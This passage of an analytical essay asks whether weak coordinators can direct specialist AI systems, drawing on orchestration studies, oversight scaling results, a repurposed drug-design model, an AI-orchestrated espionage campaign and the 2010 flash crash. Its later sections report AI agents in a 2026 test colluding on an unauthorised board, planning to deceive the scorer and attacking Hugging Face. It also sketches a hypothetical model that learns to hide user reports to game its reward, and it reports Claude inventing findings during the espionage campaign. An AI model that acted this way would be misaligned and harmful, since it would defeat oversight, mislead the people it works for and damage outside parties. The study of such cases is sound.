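When answers were limited in length, TRINITY averaged 70.4 per cent over four tests, compared with 66.0 when GPT-5 filled every role. On three tests not used in training, TRINITY averaged 54.2 and the best single model 52.3. Without the length limit, TRINITY scored 86.2 on recent programming problems and GPT-5 scored 83.8. The extra accuracy took more computation. In the length-limited tests, TRINITY's workers wrote about 2,050 tokens (words or pieces of words) per question, whereas GPT-5 alone wrote about 430, although its limit was higher.

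Xu and colleagues also trained a switch, a version that only picks one model for each question. It averaged 66.1, about the same as using GPT-5 in every role. Most of TRINITY's lead therefore seems to come from using several turns, although the switch's training method also differed.

A switch that always chose a model able to answer the question would do better. Xu and colleagues measured this ceiling by counting the questions that at least one of the seven models could answer alone. TRINITY came close to it on three of the four tests but did not clearly exceed it. Its scores therefore do not establish that the combination could answer questions that none of the models could answer alone.

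### Where the understanding was

All three studies show that a coordinator can direct systems more capable than itself. It has to identify what each worker is good at and what kind of problem it has been given. Neither seems to require much ability. Xu and colleagues found that a simple classifier could identify without error which of the four tests a question came from, using only the small model's internal state. They also tried Gemini 2.5 Pro as an untrained coordinator with the same workers. Its detailed scores average 53.8 per cent (the paper's text gives 64.1), far below TRINITY's 70.4.

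Nielsen and colleagues also trained a smaller Conductor with 3 billion parameters. By the end of training it chose the same workers as the larger one, but the larger one got better results on programming problems because it gave the workers better instructions. A coordinator that only has to choose a worker can apparently be very small, but one that has to explain the job benefits from understanding it better.

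HuggingGPT's results suggested that the coordinator's general ability limits how well the whole system performs. The newer results weaken that conclusion, because training a model specifically to coordinate can replace much of that ability. But they do not show that specialists alone are enough.

The coordinators are themselves broadly trained language models. TRINITY's 20,000 trained numbers are useful only because the rest of the small model has already learned, from a large amount of general text, to turn almost any question into an informative list of numbers. Orchestrator-8B can use an unfamiliar model after reading a description of it, which also requires a broad command of language.

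The workers were mostly general too. Orchestrator-8B made about 8.2 calls per problem. General language models received 4.6 of them, search and code tools 3.3, and models specialised in mathematics or programming only 0.3. Much of the system's ability had come from these workers. When Su and colleagues replaced GPT-5 and the other language models with ones that Orchestrator-8B had not trained with, its score fell from 37.1 to 22.0 on Humanity's Last Exam and from 80.2 to 48.8 on τ²-Bench. It still beat every other coordinator they tried with the replacement models, so it had learned something about coordination that carried over.

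In TRINITY, the workers even do the planning. The coordinator selects a thinker to act next, and a much larger model then plans how to break up the problem. Such a system may have plenty of general understanding, but very little of it is in the coordinator. The theorem of Richens and colleagues allowed for this, but premise 4 excludes it.

HuggingGPT directed narrow specialists and worked well only with a strong general model in charge. The coordinators of 2025 could be weak because they had strong general models to call. None of these studies tried a small trained coordinator that directed only narrow specialists, which would be the most direct test of premise 4. Someone who accepts Fodor's argument would expect such a system to fail when a request depended on a fact that no specialist looks for. A sceptic could reply that training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 30.6 to 37.1 per cent with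 the same tools, and might help a coordinator of specialists as much.

Even a successful result would apply only to problems like those in the tests, where every question had a known answer and nobody was trying to make the system fail.

### Whether a weaker model can catch a stronger one's mistakes

Sending a problem to the right model is a different skill from judging the answer that comes back. TRINITY leaves the judging to one of the larger models, which it chooses as verifier. During training, all three coordinators relied on software or another model to compare their final answers with correct ones. An answer key lets a weak judge mark work it could never have done, but most work outside tests doesn't have an answer key.

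There is some evidence that a small coordinator can react to a worker's failures without an answer key. Nielsen and colleagues gave the Conductor extra training that let it see the result of its first plan and make another. On the programming test BigCodeBench, it then relied less on GPT-5, which was doing unexpectedly badly, and more on Claude and Gemini. Its score rose from 37.8 to 40.0 per cent. In several cases on the same test, GPT-5 broke strict formatting rules when it was the final checker, and replacing it with a much smaller open model solved the problem. But subtle reasoning errors are much harder to catch than formatting errors, which anyone who knows the rules can see.

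In 2023, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied a related question in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*: what a strong model learns from a weak teacher. They first trained a small model on a task with correct answers. The small model then labelled new examples, making some mistakes, and they trained a larger model on those labels. To measure the result, they asked how much of the gap between the two models the larger one had closed:

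(score of the strong model with weak labels − score of the weak model) / (score of the strong model with correct labels − score of the weak model).

If the weak model scores 60, the strong model trained on correct labels scores 90, and the strong model trained on the weak model's labels scores 75, the last has recovered half the gap between the first two. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when the weak model was at the level of the much older GPT-2. A change to the training that let GPT-4 keep its own confident answers when they differed from the weak model's raised this to nearly 80 per cent. In predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, training without this change recovered only about 10 per cent.

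GPT-4 probably did well because it already had the relevant knowledge, and the labels, although often wrong, were enough to indicate which task to apply it to. This is encouraging for training systems more capable than their supervisors. But it does not help a coordinator decide whether to act on an answer, because GPT-4 did well by departing from its teacher's mistakes, and the teacher never had to identify which of GPT-4's answers were right. Burns and colleagues also warned that future models might become good at imitating their supervisors' errors, which would make weak labels less useful.

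Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured oversight more directly in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*. They had language models of different abilities play games in which one side tried to deceive and the other tried to prevent it. In one game, the overseer had to find a flaw planted in a computer program. They rated the models on a scale like the one for chess players, on which a side with a 400-point lead should score about ten points for every one its opponent scores. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points stronger than the original overseer, even with a chain of intermediate models, each overseeing a somewhat stronger one. The estimated success rate was 52 per cent in debates, 14 per cent in the party game Mafia, 10 per cent for the planted flaws and 9 per cent in a war game. The rates were lower against still stronger systems.

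These rates apply to opponents that try to deceive, and ordinary mistakes should be easier to find. But if a coordinator caught only one error in ten, the twenty-step chain in the previous section would succeed about 40 per cent of the time, hardly better than the 36 per cent with no checking. A weak coordinator can therefore run a system of stronger models quite well if it has an answer key, a test program or some other outside check, but otherwise it mostly has to trust them.

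### How general single models had become by late 2026

The first half of premise 5, that no AI has general understanding, has become much harder to defend since Bundy wrote.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would take. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put the time horizon at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. A later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. By May 2026 METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but considered its own test tasks too short to measure longer horizons reliably.

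METR's tasks mostly involve software, so a long time horizon is stronger evidence that a model can persist at a task than that it has a broad range of skills. But a sixteen-hour programming job requires dividing up the work, testing partial results and changing plans when something fails. This is a coordinator's work, and a single model now does it for itself, at least in software.

ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, comes closer to testing how a model handles new situations. Its small interactive games have no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the aim by trying things. People can solve all of them. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September.

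GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9 per cent on the same day with a different harness, the program that passes information between a model and the game. This harness used features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a game. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other models, and does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is an AGI. The difference between the scores also matters for the question of combinations. Keeping the relevant part of a long record in view is a small version of Fodor's problem, and a better program around the same model raised its score by 37 points.

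In other, less impressive results, models carried out long stretches of work but still needed people to correct its course or judge its value. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern", but people had to intervene in more than half of its successful tasks of four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

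ARC-AGI-3 is a reasonable test of how well a model judges new situations in simple environments, and by late 2026 one model had done well on it. It is harder to test whether a model knows which facts matter or can tell when a result makes no sense. The person who writes a test question has already decided what is relevant, but Fodor was concerned with facts that nobody thought to include.

If defenders of premise 5 can dismiss any good score by saying that the test was too narrow, the premise no longer predicts what AI systems will fail to do, and it offers no reassurance. A more useful version would name an ability that a dangerous coordinator needs and current models lack. The best candidate is probably the ability to judge one's own results in open-ended work. The evidence that models lack this ability is still thin, since Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers. A coordinator also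 might not need it for harmful tasks whose results are easy to check, such as breaking into a computer, where the attempt either gains access or fails.

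## A drug-design model in 2022 and an espionage campaign in 2025

Cicero could harm its opponents only in a board game, and the coordinators that NVIDIA and Sakana AI trained only answered test questions. People have also used AI for tasks that could do real harm. In 2022 scientists at a drug company described, as a warning, how they had reversed the aim of a specialised model. In 2025 hackers had a general model direct ordinary security tools against about 30 organisations. Both cases concern serious harm within one domain, which the five premises never ruled out, rather than a bid for control or the breakdown of a system that people depend on. They still bear on premise 4 because people did some of the coordinator's work in each case, and what they did gives some idea of how much understanding that work took.

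### The drug-design model

The company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, uses AI to look for treatments for rare and communicable diseases. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the organisers of a conference on chemical and biological weapons asked the company in 2020 to speak about how somebody might misuse such software. Its scientists later admitted that they had never thought about this before, in a paper quoted in King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022).

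The model normally searches for molecules that should work as drugs without poisoning the patient. Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins of the company made it search for poisonous ones instead. In under six hours it generated about 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules predicted to be even more toxic. Urbina and Ekins stopped there because they were uneasy, and did not narrow down the list or test any of the molecules.

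People supplied all the coordination, with very little effort. The dumb machines that Bundy worried about do harm because people trust them with tasks they do badly. The drug-design model was worrying because it was good at its task and two people could change what the task was for. That makes it harder to assume that a specialised system can do only small damage in its own field.

However, nobody made or tested any of the molecules on the list. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of drug-design methods, points out that the experiment showed how easily people can redirect such a search, but not that the candidates were toxic. The known weapons on the list are some evidence that the model's predictions were not arbitrary, but weak evidence about molecules that no chemist has ever studied.

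The model made candidates easy to generate, but someone would still have to judge which predictions to believe. A chemist who spent ten minutes on each candidate would need about 6,700 hours, or more than three years of full-time work. Skilled people would then have to make a substance and test whether the prediction was right. Turning the substance into a weapon would be a separate task.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who works on biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that in past weapons programmes, things that seemed possible in theory had repeatedly failed in practice. She thought it premature to regulate the software before anyone had shown that it helped with the practical work. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought that generating candidate molecules quickly could still speed up the process. Which of them is right depends on whether a shortage of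 candidates ever held weapons programmes back, which the experiment could not show. The measures Urbina and his co-authors recommended included controlled access to such models and a hotline for reporting suspicious work.

### Novices with a language model

A general model might supply some of the missing skill by advising a person who lacks it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. The participants spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 working on five laboratory tasks that together model a demanding procedure in virology, without help from anyone who knew how to do it. The study randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and the best language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have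 only the internet.

Four of the 77 (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 (6.6 per cent). A difference of one person is no evidence that the models hindered anyone, but the models clearly did not give novices the skills of a virologist.

The models may have helped in smaller ways. On the task where they seemed most useful, 68.8 per cent of people with access to them succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without, a difference that could be due to chance. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that access to a language model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. Their 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with a slight hindrance as well as a large benefit. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

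The models gave good instructions for routine procedures but often gave wrong answers on a task that required more analysis. Hong and colleagues suspect that an expert would have noticed many of these errors, while a novice may not know enough to recognise them or to ask the right follow-up question. On the one task where the researchers could check, people who used the models more did not do better. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful source, perhaps because manual work is easier to copy from a video than from text.

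The novices acted as the coordinators, and most of them failed despite having general understanding. This is consistent with premise 4, which makes such understanding necessary. It was not sufficient here because the work also required hands-on training and enough knowledge of the field to check the advice.

The trial has serious limits, and one is that it was too small for such rare successes. Its designers had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the other group to complete the core sequence. At the rate that occurred, a trial of this size had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The organisers also provided an equipped laboratory and the materials, and they kept the tasks separate. A real novice would have a harder time, with a whole project to carry through. But the trial may also understate how much AI can help, because the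 models date from the middle of 2025 and the participants had only four hours of training in using them. Hong and colleagues warn against reading the result as a worst case.

### Agents that operate the tools themselves

A language model can also run scientific software itself, with no novice in between. This is much closer to the combination Bundy's argument is about, because the programs, such as one that predicts the shapes of proteins, are truly specialised.

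*Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on a protein-design job that somebody could misuse, split into one planning task and eight execution steps. Seven models refused every task. Of the rest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro did best, and both picked suitable tools in every attempt. Human specialists tried three of the nine tasks. The table gives their average scores and those of the two models on a scale from 0 to 1.

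| | Writing a complete plan | Running the design tool | Choosing the best designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Human specialists | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.70 |

The models were much weaker at two steps that required them to apply biological knowledge to the design before running any tool. Gemini 3 Pro earned full marks in 3 attempts out of 10 at each of these. Cai and colleagues suggest multiplying the success rates to estimate how often a model would get the whole job right. For Gemini 3 Pro this gives

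1 × 1 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 1 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.027,

or about one time in 37. Every other model had at least one step at which it never earned full marks, so its estimate is zero.

The estimate is generous because the test's designers had already divided the job into steps and gave the agent correct inputs at each one, which is work a coordinator would have to do. It is also strict, because it counts any flaw as a failure, and a partly right answer may sometimes be enough. The failures were concentrated in deciding which facts about the protein mattered rather than in operating the software, as premise 4 predicts.

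*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on three computer-based tasks that require both biology and programming. Every model scored beat the median human expert on each task. The experts averaged only 0.20 to 0.33 out of 1, but they had at most five hours per task, so the result partly reflects time pressure. The models did best where the methods are well documented, and a few earned perfect scores. They did worst on a problem with no published solution, which some of the newest models refused to attempt.

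Liu and colleagues then tested one task in a laboratory. A model wrote the instructions for a liquid-handling robot, while a human assistant described the equipment and passed error messages back to the model. All three runs of a routine procedure worked. The model had done worse in simulation, where it often submitted its instructions without checking them properly. In the laboratory, nobody started the procedure until the robot's software accepted the instructions, and the model usually corrected a fault as soon as it received the error message, without needing a competent judge to point the fault out.

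These results are compatible with those of the novice trial, because the novices had none of the advantages present here. The robot did not need trained hands, the assistant knew what to report, and the procedure was standard.

Neither evaluation shows how much the specialised tools added. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) argues that earlier tests mostly measured dangerous knowledge, or allowed tools only for minor parts of the task, and so didn't measure how much biological tools increase an agent's capabilities. A good test would give the same agent the same task with and without the tools. Chemistry, the field of the 2022 experiment, has had less attention than biology, according to *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*.

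### How the espionage campaign worked

Hackers do not need a laboratory, and they usually find out quickly whether an attempt has worked. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed hackers using its model Claude. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic attributes the operation to a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a "handful" of successful intrusions.

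Most of the attackers' tools were free programs that security professionals use to test their own networks, such as network scanners and password crackers, and each does one specialised job. The attackers put most of their own engineering into connecting these programs to Claude. One copy of Claude broke the work into technical tasks for other copies, which ran the tools. A conventional program kept track of each operation and passed results from one stage to the next. Anthropic concluded that the ability to attack computers increasingly comes from coordinating widely available tools rather than from inventing new ones.

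So the combination did something that none of its specialists could do, which counts against premise 3. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) reports the same for AI models, which could be harmful in combination even when each was safe on its own. But the campaign does not refute premise 4, because a general model directed the specialists. If anything, this suggests that the attackers thought they needed a general model.

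### What people still decided

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the step from studying a network to breaking into it, authorised the use of stolen passwords to go further into the network, and made the final decision about which data to take and keep. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

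The share of the work Claude did is a poor measure of how much of the understanding it supplied. Ten minutes spent deciding whether to break into a foreign government agency may involve more judgement about unfamiliar consequences than four hours of scanning its network. Claude could evidently choose the right tool for each task, while people kept the decisions that depended on matters outside computer security, such as whether a target was worth the risk of exposure. It is unclear whether they had to, because although Claude may have been unable to make these decisions well, an intelligence service might also refuse to delegate them to a very capable junior officer.

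Claude also frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, so the attackers had to check everything it reported. For example, it claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, an error anyone can expose by trying them. It also presented public information as an important discovery. This is harder to catch, because the information may be accurate and its importance depends on what is already known elsewhere. Fodor had this sort of relevance in mind. In espionage, somebody has to judge whether the stolen information is worth having, even after a successful break-in. Anthropic regards the false claims as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

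### Doubts about the report

Anthropic's account met with considerable suspicion. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, who accused the company of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Another critic complained that the report focused on what Claude could do for intruders and gave defenders little they could use. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reports that other researchers doubted the figure for autonomy, and Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* describes the same disagreement.

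LeCun questions Anthropic's motive, but a company with a motive to exaggerate may still be right. Anthropic also volunteered that its model kept making things up, which would be unlikely if it only wanted to impress people. The doubt about autonomy is more substantial. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude. It inferred the division of labour from the volume, speed and pattern of the requests, which are convincing evidence that nobody was typing each one by hand. But it couldn't tell from them how many weeks the attackers spent building their software, or what they did with other tools. The 80 to 90 per cent is therefore best read as Claude's share of the work that passed through it. Its share of the whole campaign was probably lower.

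Later cases make the general pattern easier to believe. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of them, AI carried out or orchestrated the work, and people often supervised rather than doing it themselves, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). This report did give security teams technical signs of the attacks to look for, and Martin (2026) notes in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that experts largely applauded it. But it gave no overall figures for misuse. Anthropic picked the cases because they were notable and new, so "most of them" does not mean most attacks, or even most attacks that involve Claude.

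### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

Anthropic's investigators also used Claude, to analyse the enormous amount of data the investigation produced. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman had already argued more generally, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, that both sides can use the same tools. They object to the usual picture of a contest between people and AI because people will use every tool they have, including AI, so a system that tried to seize control would face people with AI systems of their own.

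Barak and Edelman argue differently from Bundy and would probably reject premise 3. They point out that a large enough grid of simple cells, each storing almost nothing and reacting only to its neighbours, can imitate any computer. People have likewise used language and printing to achieve together what no individual could. If limited parts can add up to almost anything, their limits are no reassurance. Barak and Edelman instead find reassurance in the difference between short-term and long-term goals.

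When a system has a short-term goal, people can judge what it produces, such as a program or a bridge design, on its own merits, but nobody can assess a long-term strategy with confidence until someone has carried it out. Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, the other run entirely by AI. They doubt that the all-AI firm would win by much, because events become harder to predict further ahead, and beyond some point a cleverer planner does no better than a simple rule. So they expect superior intelligence to help an engineer far more than a chief executive. As evidence, they cite the Swedish army's cognitive tests, on which doctors averaged 7.4 and the heads of large companies 6.7, although the company heads earned three times as much.

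GTG-1002 divided its work this way, with people in charge of strategy and AI in charge of tactics, but here the people with short-term AI were the attackers. Barak and Edelman acknowledge that people will use AI for warfare and manipulation, but they set this danger aside to concentrate on whether AI itself could take control.

A researcher on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, conceded in a reply to the essay that AI will probably have its greatest advantage in short, well-defined tasks, and that deliberately focusing on narrow systems could postpone the danger considerably. The researcher put the chance of an AI takeover at only 10 to 20 per cent. The researcher was less impressed by the Swedish figures, since the heads of large companies still scored well above average and needed experience that no cognitive test measures.

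Its main objection is that defence will be much harder than the essay supposes. If AI becomes better than people at short tasks, people will depend on AI to watch and contain other AI. If the defending systems have the same faults as the systems they guard against, they might help those systems instead of containing them. People would then be trying to keep order among a vast number of systems that do nearly all the work and whose goals do not include human welfare.

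According to the reply, a system might also acquire a long-term goal that nobody wanted. Suppose a company trains an AI to write software and rewards it when users report few problems in the first hour. This rewards good software, but also software that hides the reports. The company later discovers some of the tampering and trains against it. The AI may then learn not to tamper, or it may learn to tamper only in ways that nobody will discover later. In the second case it has to care about what happens long after the first hour, although its makers only wanted working software.

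Supporters of the essay can answer that companies would pay for such faults themselves, as they do for dishonest accounting, and would therefore look for the cause. That is plausible for faults that keep coming back, but less so if an easy change to the training makes the visible trouble disappear. This strong form of the mechanism remains hypothetical, but it is no longer far-fetched that defenders' own systems might become the attackers, since in July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test.

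Having the same tools helps defenders most when they can check what those tools do and their systems are about as capable as the attackers'. Anthropic's investigators had both advantages, because they were using the same model on records they could read. They were also lucky that the hackers had used a service Anthropic could monitor. If the hackers had run a comparable model on their own computers, no AI company would have seen the requests.

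What defenders can do also depends on the field. In computer security, they can use AI to find a flaw and repair it before anyone exploits it. Barak and Edelman hope that AI will make it practical to prove mathematically that important software is secure. The drug-design model can predict that a molecule is poisonous, but defenders can't use that prediction to make people immune to it, so they have to act earlier, by controlling who can use the models or make the substances.

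How much a better defence helps also depends on how many successes the attacker needs. Suppose a group tries 30 targets and each attempt independently has a one in six chance of success, so that about five intrusions are expected. If the defenders halve that success rate, the expected number falls to 2.5, and the losses from espionage fall with it. But the chance of at least one success falls only from 99.6 per cent to about 93 per cent. If a single success would be catastrophic, the defenders would have to stop all but about one attempt in 285 to reduce that chance to 10 per cent.

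## Harm without an appointed coordinator

In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, people chose the targets and one copy of Claude divided the work among other copies. Premise 4 is about how much such a coordinator must understand. But programs can also affect each other when nobody has appointed a coordinator. This happened in the American financial markets on 6 May 2010, among trading programs that each followed a few simple rules, and in an OpenAI test in July 2026, among general models that were supposed to work alone.

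### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Investors were already nervous that day about Greek government debt. By the afternoon the main American share indices were down more than 4 per cent from the previous day's close. They then fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, according to the official summary reprinted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010). CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that the Dow Jones index dropped by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value.

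The standard account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the American agencies that regulate futures and shares. It traces the crash to the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. One contract was then worth a little over $50,000.

At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Mother Jones' *What caused flash crash* (2010) identifies the company as Waddell & Reed Financial of Kansas. Its program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale was taking. No trader had changed its position in the E-mini by so much in one day that year.

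Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly and seldom hold much for long. Others were arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between closely related assets. As the E-mini became cheaper than the shares it represents, they bought E-minis and sold the shares, or funds that held them, which spread the selling to the share market.

The high-frequency traders soon held as many contracts as they wanted and began to sell, largely to each other, which the regulators compared to passing a hot potato. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all E-mini trading, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200.

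By 2:45:28 the fund company's program had sold about 35,000 contracts for roughly $1.9 billion. The remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The safeguard was designed to prevent a chain of sales from moving the price by more than 6 index points. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no sales went through. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

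The share market had no such safeguard. CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, testified that shares kept falling steeply after the E-mini had stopped. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. Some were at a penny or less and others at $100,000, according to the passages quoted by TraderPlanet. By 3:08 most prices were close to their earlier levels, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

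### How simple rules made a loop

On 6 May the programs formed a chain whose output came back round to the start:

1. The fund company's program sold contracts to high-frequency traders.
2. Their programs reached the limit of what they would hold and sold to each other, so the same contract changed hands many times.
3. Every resale added to the volume of trading.
4. In the next minute, the fund company's program sold 9 per cent of that larger volume.
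5. The new contracts reached traders who were already trying to get rid of theirs, which pushed the price down and led to more resales.

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the second step. Suppose that other trading comes to B contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells changes hands m times within the minute, counting the first sale. If the program sells s contracts in one minute, then in the next it sells

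0.09 × (B + m × s).

Let B be 10,000. If nobody resells anything, m is 1 and the program settles at about 990 contracts a minute. If m is 5, it settles at about 1,640, and if m is 10, it gradually rises to 9,000. Once m passes 11.1, each contract sold leads to more than one further sale a minute later, and the rate keeps growing until the program runs out of contracts or something stops it. The real market was more complicated, and nobody knows what m was. But whoever set the 9 per cent figure could not have known how fast the program would sell, because that depended on other people's programs.

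The rule made some sense, because heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers, so a large sale lowers the price less. On 6 May, much of the trading consisted of traders passing the same contracts back and forth, but the program measured only volume and could not tell the difference. The regulators found that the same company had made a sale of this size before, partly by hand and partly with programs that also considered price and time. Selling 75,000 contracts took more than five hours on that occasion and about 20 minutes on 6 May.

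None of the other programs needed to understand the market either. A high-frequency trader's program could work from its own holdings and the latest prices. An arbitrage program compared two prices. Many private investors had left stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell if a price falls below a set level, and these required only one price. The exchange's matching program was the closest thing to a coordinator, since it connected all the traders, but it only paired orders, taking the best price first and then the earliest, with no understanding of the market.

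The pause that ended the fall in the E-mini also required no understanding. The safeguard reacted to the size of the price movement and would have done the same whatever the cause. One response was enough because the safeguard worked rather like the lever that resets Ashby's clock.

### The dispute over causes

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before. They found that high-frequency traders responded to price changes during the crash as they had on the calmer days. So the crash did not require any of these traders' programs to malfunction. Slower intermediaries did change their behaviour. The two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

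Kyle concludes in his slides *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that the high-frequency traders' holdings were too small either to have caused the crash or to have prevented it. The traders slowed the fall at first by buying and then worsened it by selling. He also thinks the surge of resales probably increased the damage by speeding up the fund company's program. His conclusions agree with the regulators' account but do not independently confirm it, because the regulators relied partly on an early version of the same research.

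Nanex, a market data company, blamed the high-frequency traders. According to the trading website NexusFi, Nanex dated the start of the crash to 2:42:44, when one or more large trading firms reached their limits and abruptly sold. Nanex also argued that the fund company's program never placed orders to sell immediately at whatever price was available. That claim looks wrong, since a later study cited by Kirilenko and colleagues found that half the program's orders were of this kind.

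In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, with spoofing, which means misleading other traders about demand by placing large orders one intends to cancel. He later pleaded guilty. He had spoofed on the day of the crash, but also on many other days when no crash followed, so his orders can be at most part of the explanation.

These accounts differ over who contributed most to the crash, but all of them describe simple programs reacting to each other's orders. A system that people depend on broke down, as Bundy implied when he cited the crash as a warning, but nobody gained control of anything. The crash did less lasting harm than it might have because share prices can recover. A similar loop among programs that control physical equipment could be much worse, because nobody can undo the burnout of a power station or the launch of a missile.

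### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a particular program and bring back a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work in isolation.

About 1,200 AI agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them went on to attack the AI company Hugging Face. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, both research organisations, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. OpenAI's own technical report, published at the same time, calls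 the incident the "first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization".

All the agents were general models. About 95 per cent were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Any of these agents could have coordinated the others, so the attack is not evidence about what specialists could do together. But it does test whether a group of general models needs someone to appoint a coordinator before it can do serious harm.

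The main message board began on the evening of 8 July, when an agent that took the name PHASEONE10841 decided that its task was impossible and asked whether anyone had an idea. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. Impossible tasks explain much of the interest in the board. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198.

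The agents were trying to get passing scores on tasks they could not do. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right flags without breaking into anything. They could have submitted these flags and passed, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how the agents had obtained them. But the agents had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check this, so they spent the following days looking for ways to deceive it.

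### Who shared out the work

About ten hours after the board began, a newer agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 introduced itself. It had a much larger allowance of computing time, so PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of findings and left it to continue the work. The newer agent wrote that it should find a way to delegate, "not own everything", and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed parts of the work on. Wijk and colleagues checked 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had at some point received work that originated with the newer agent.

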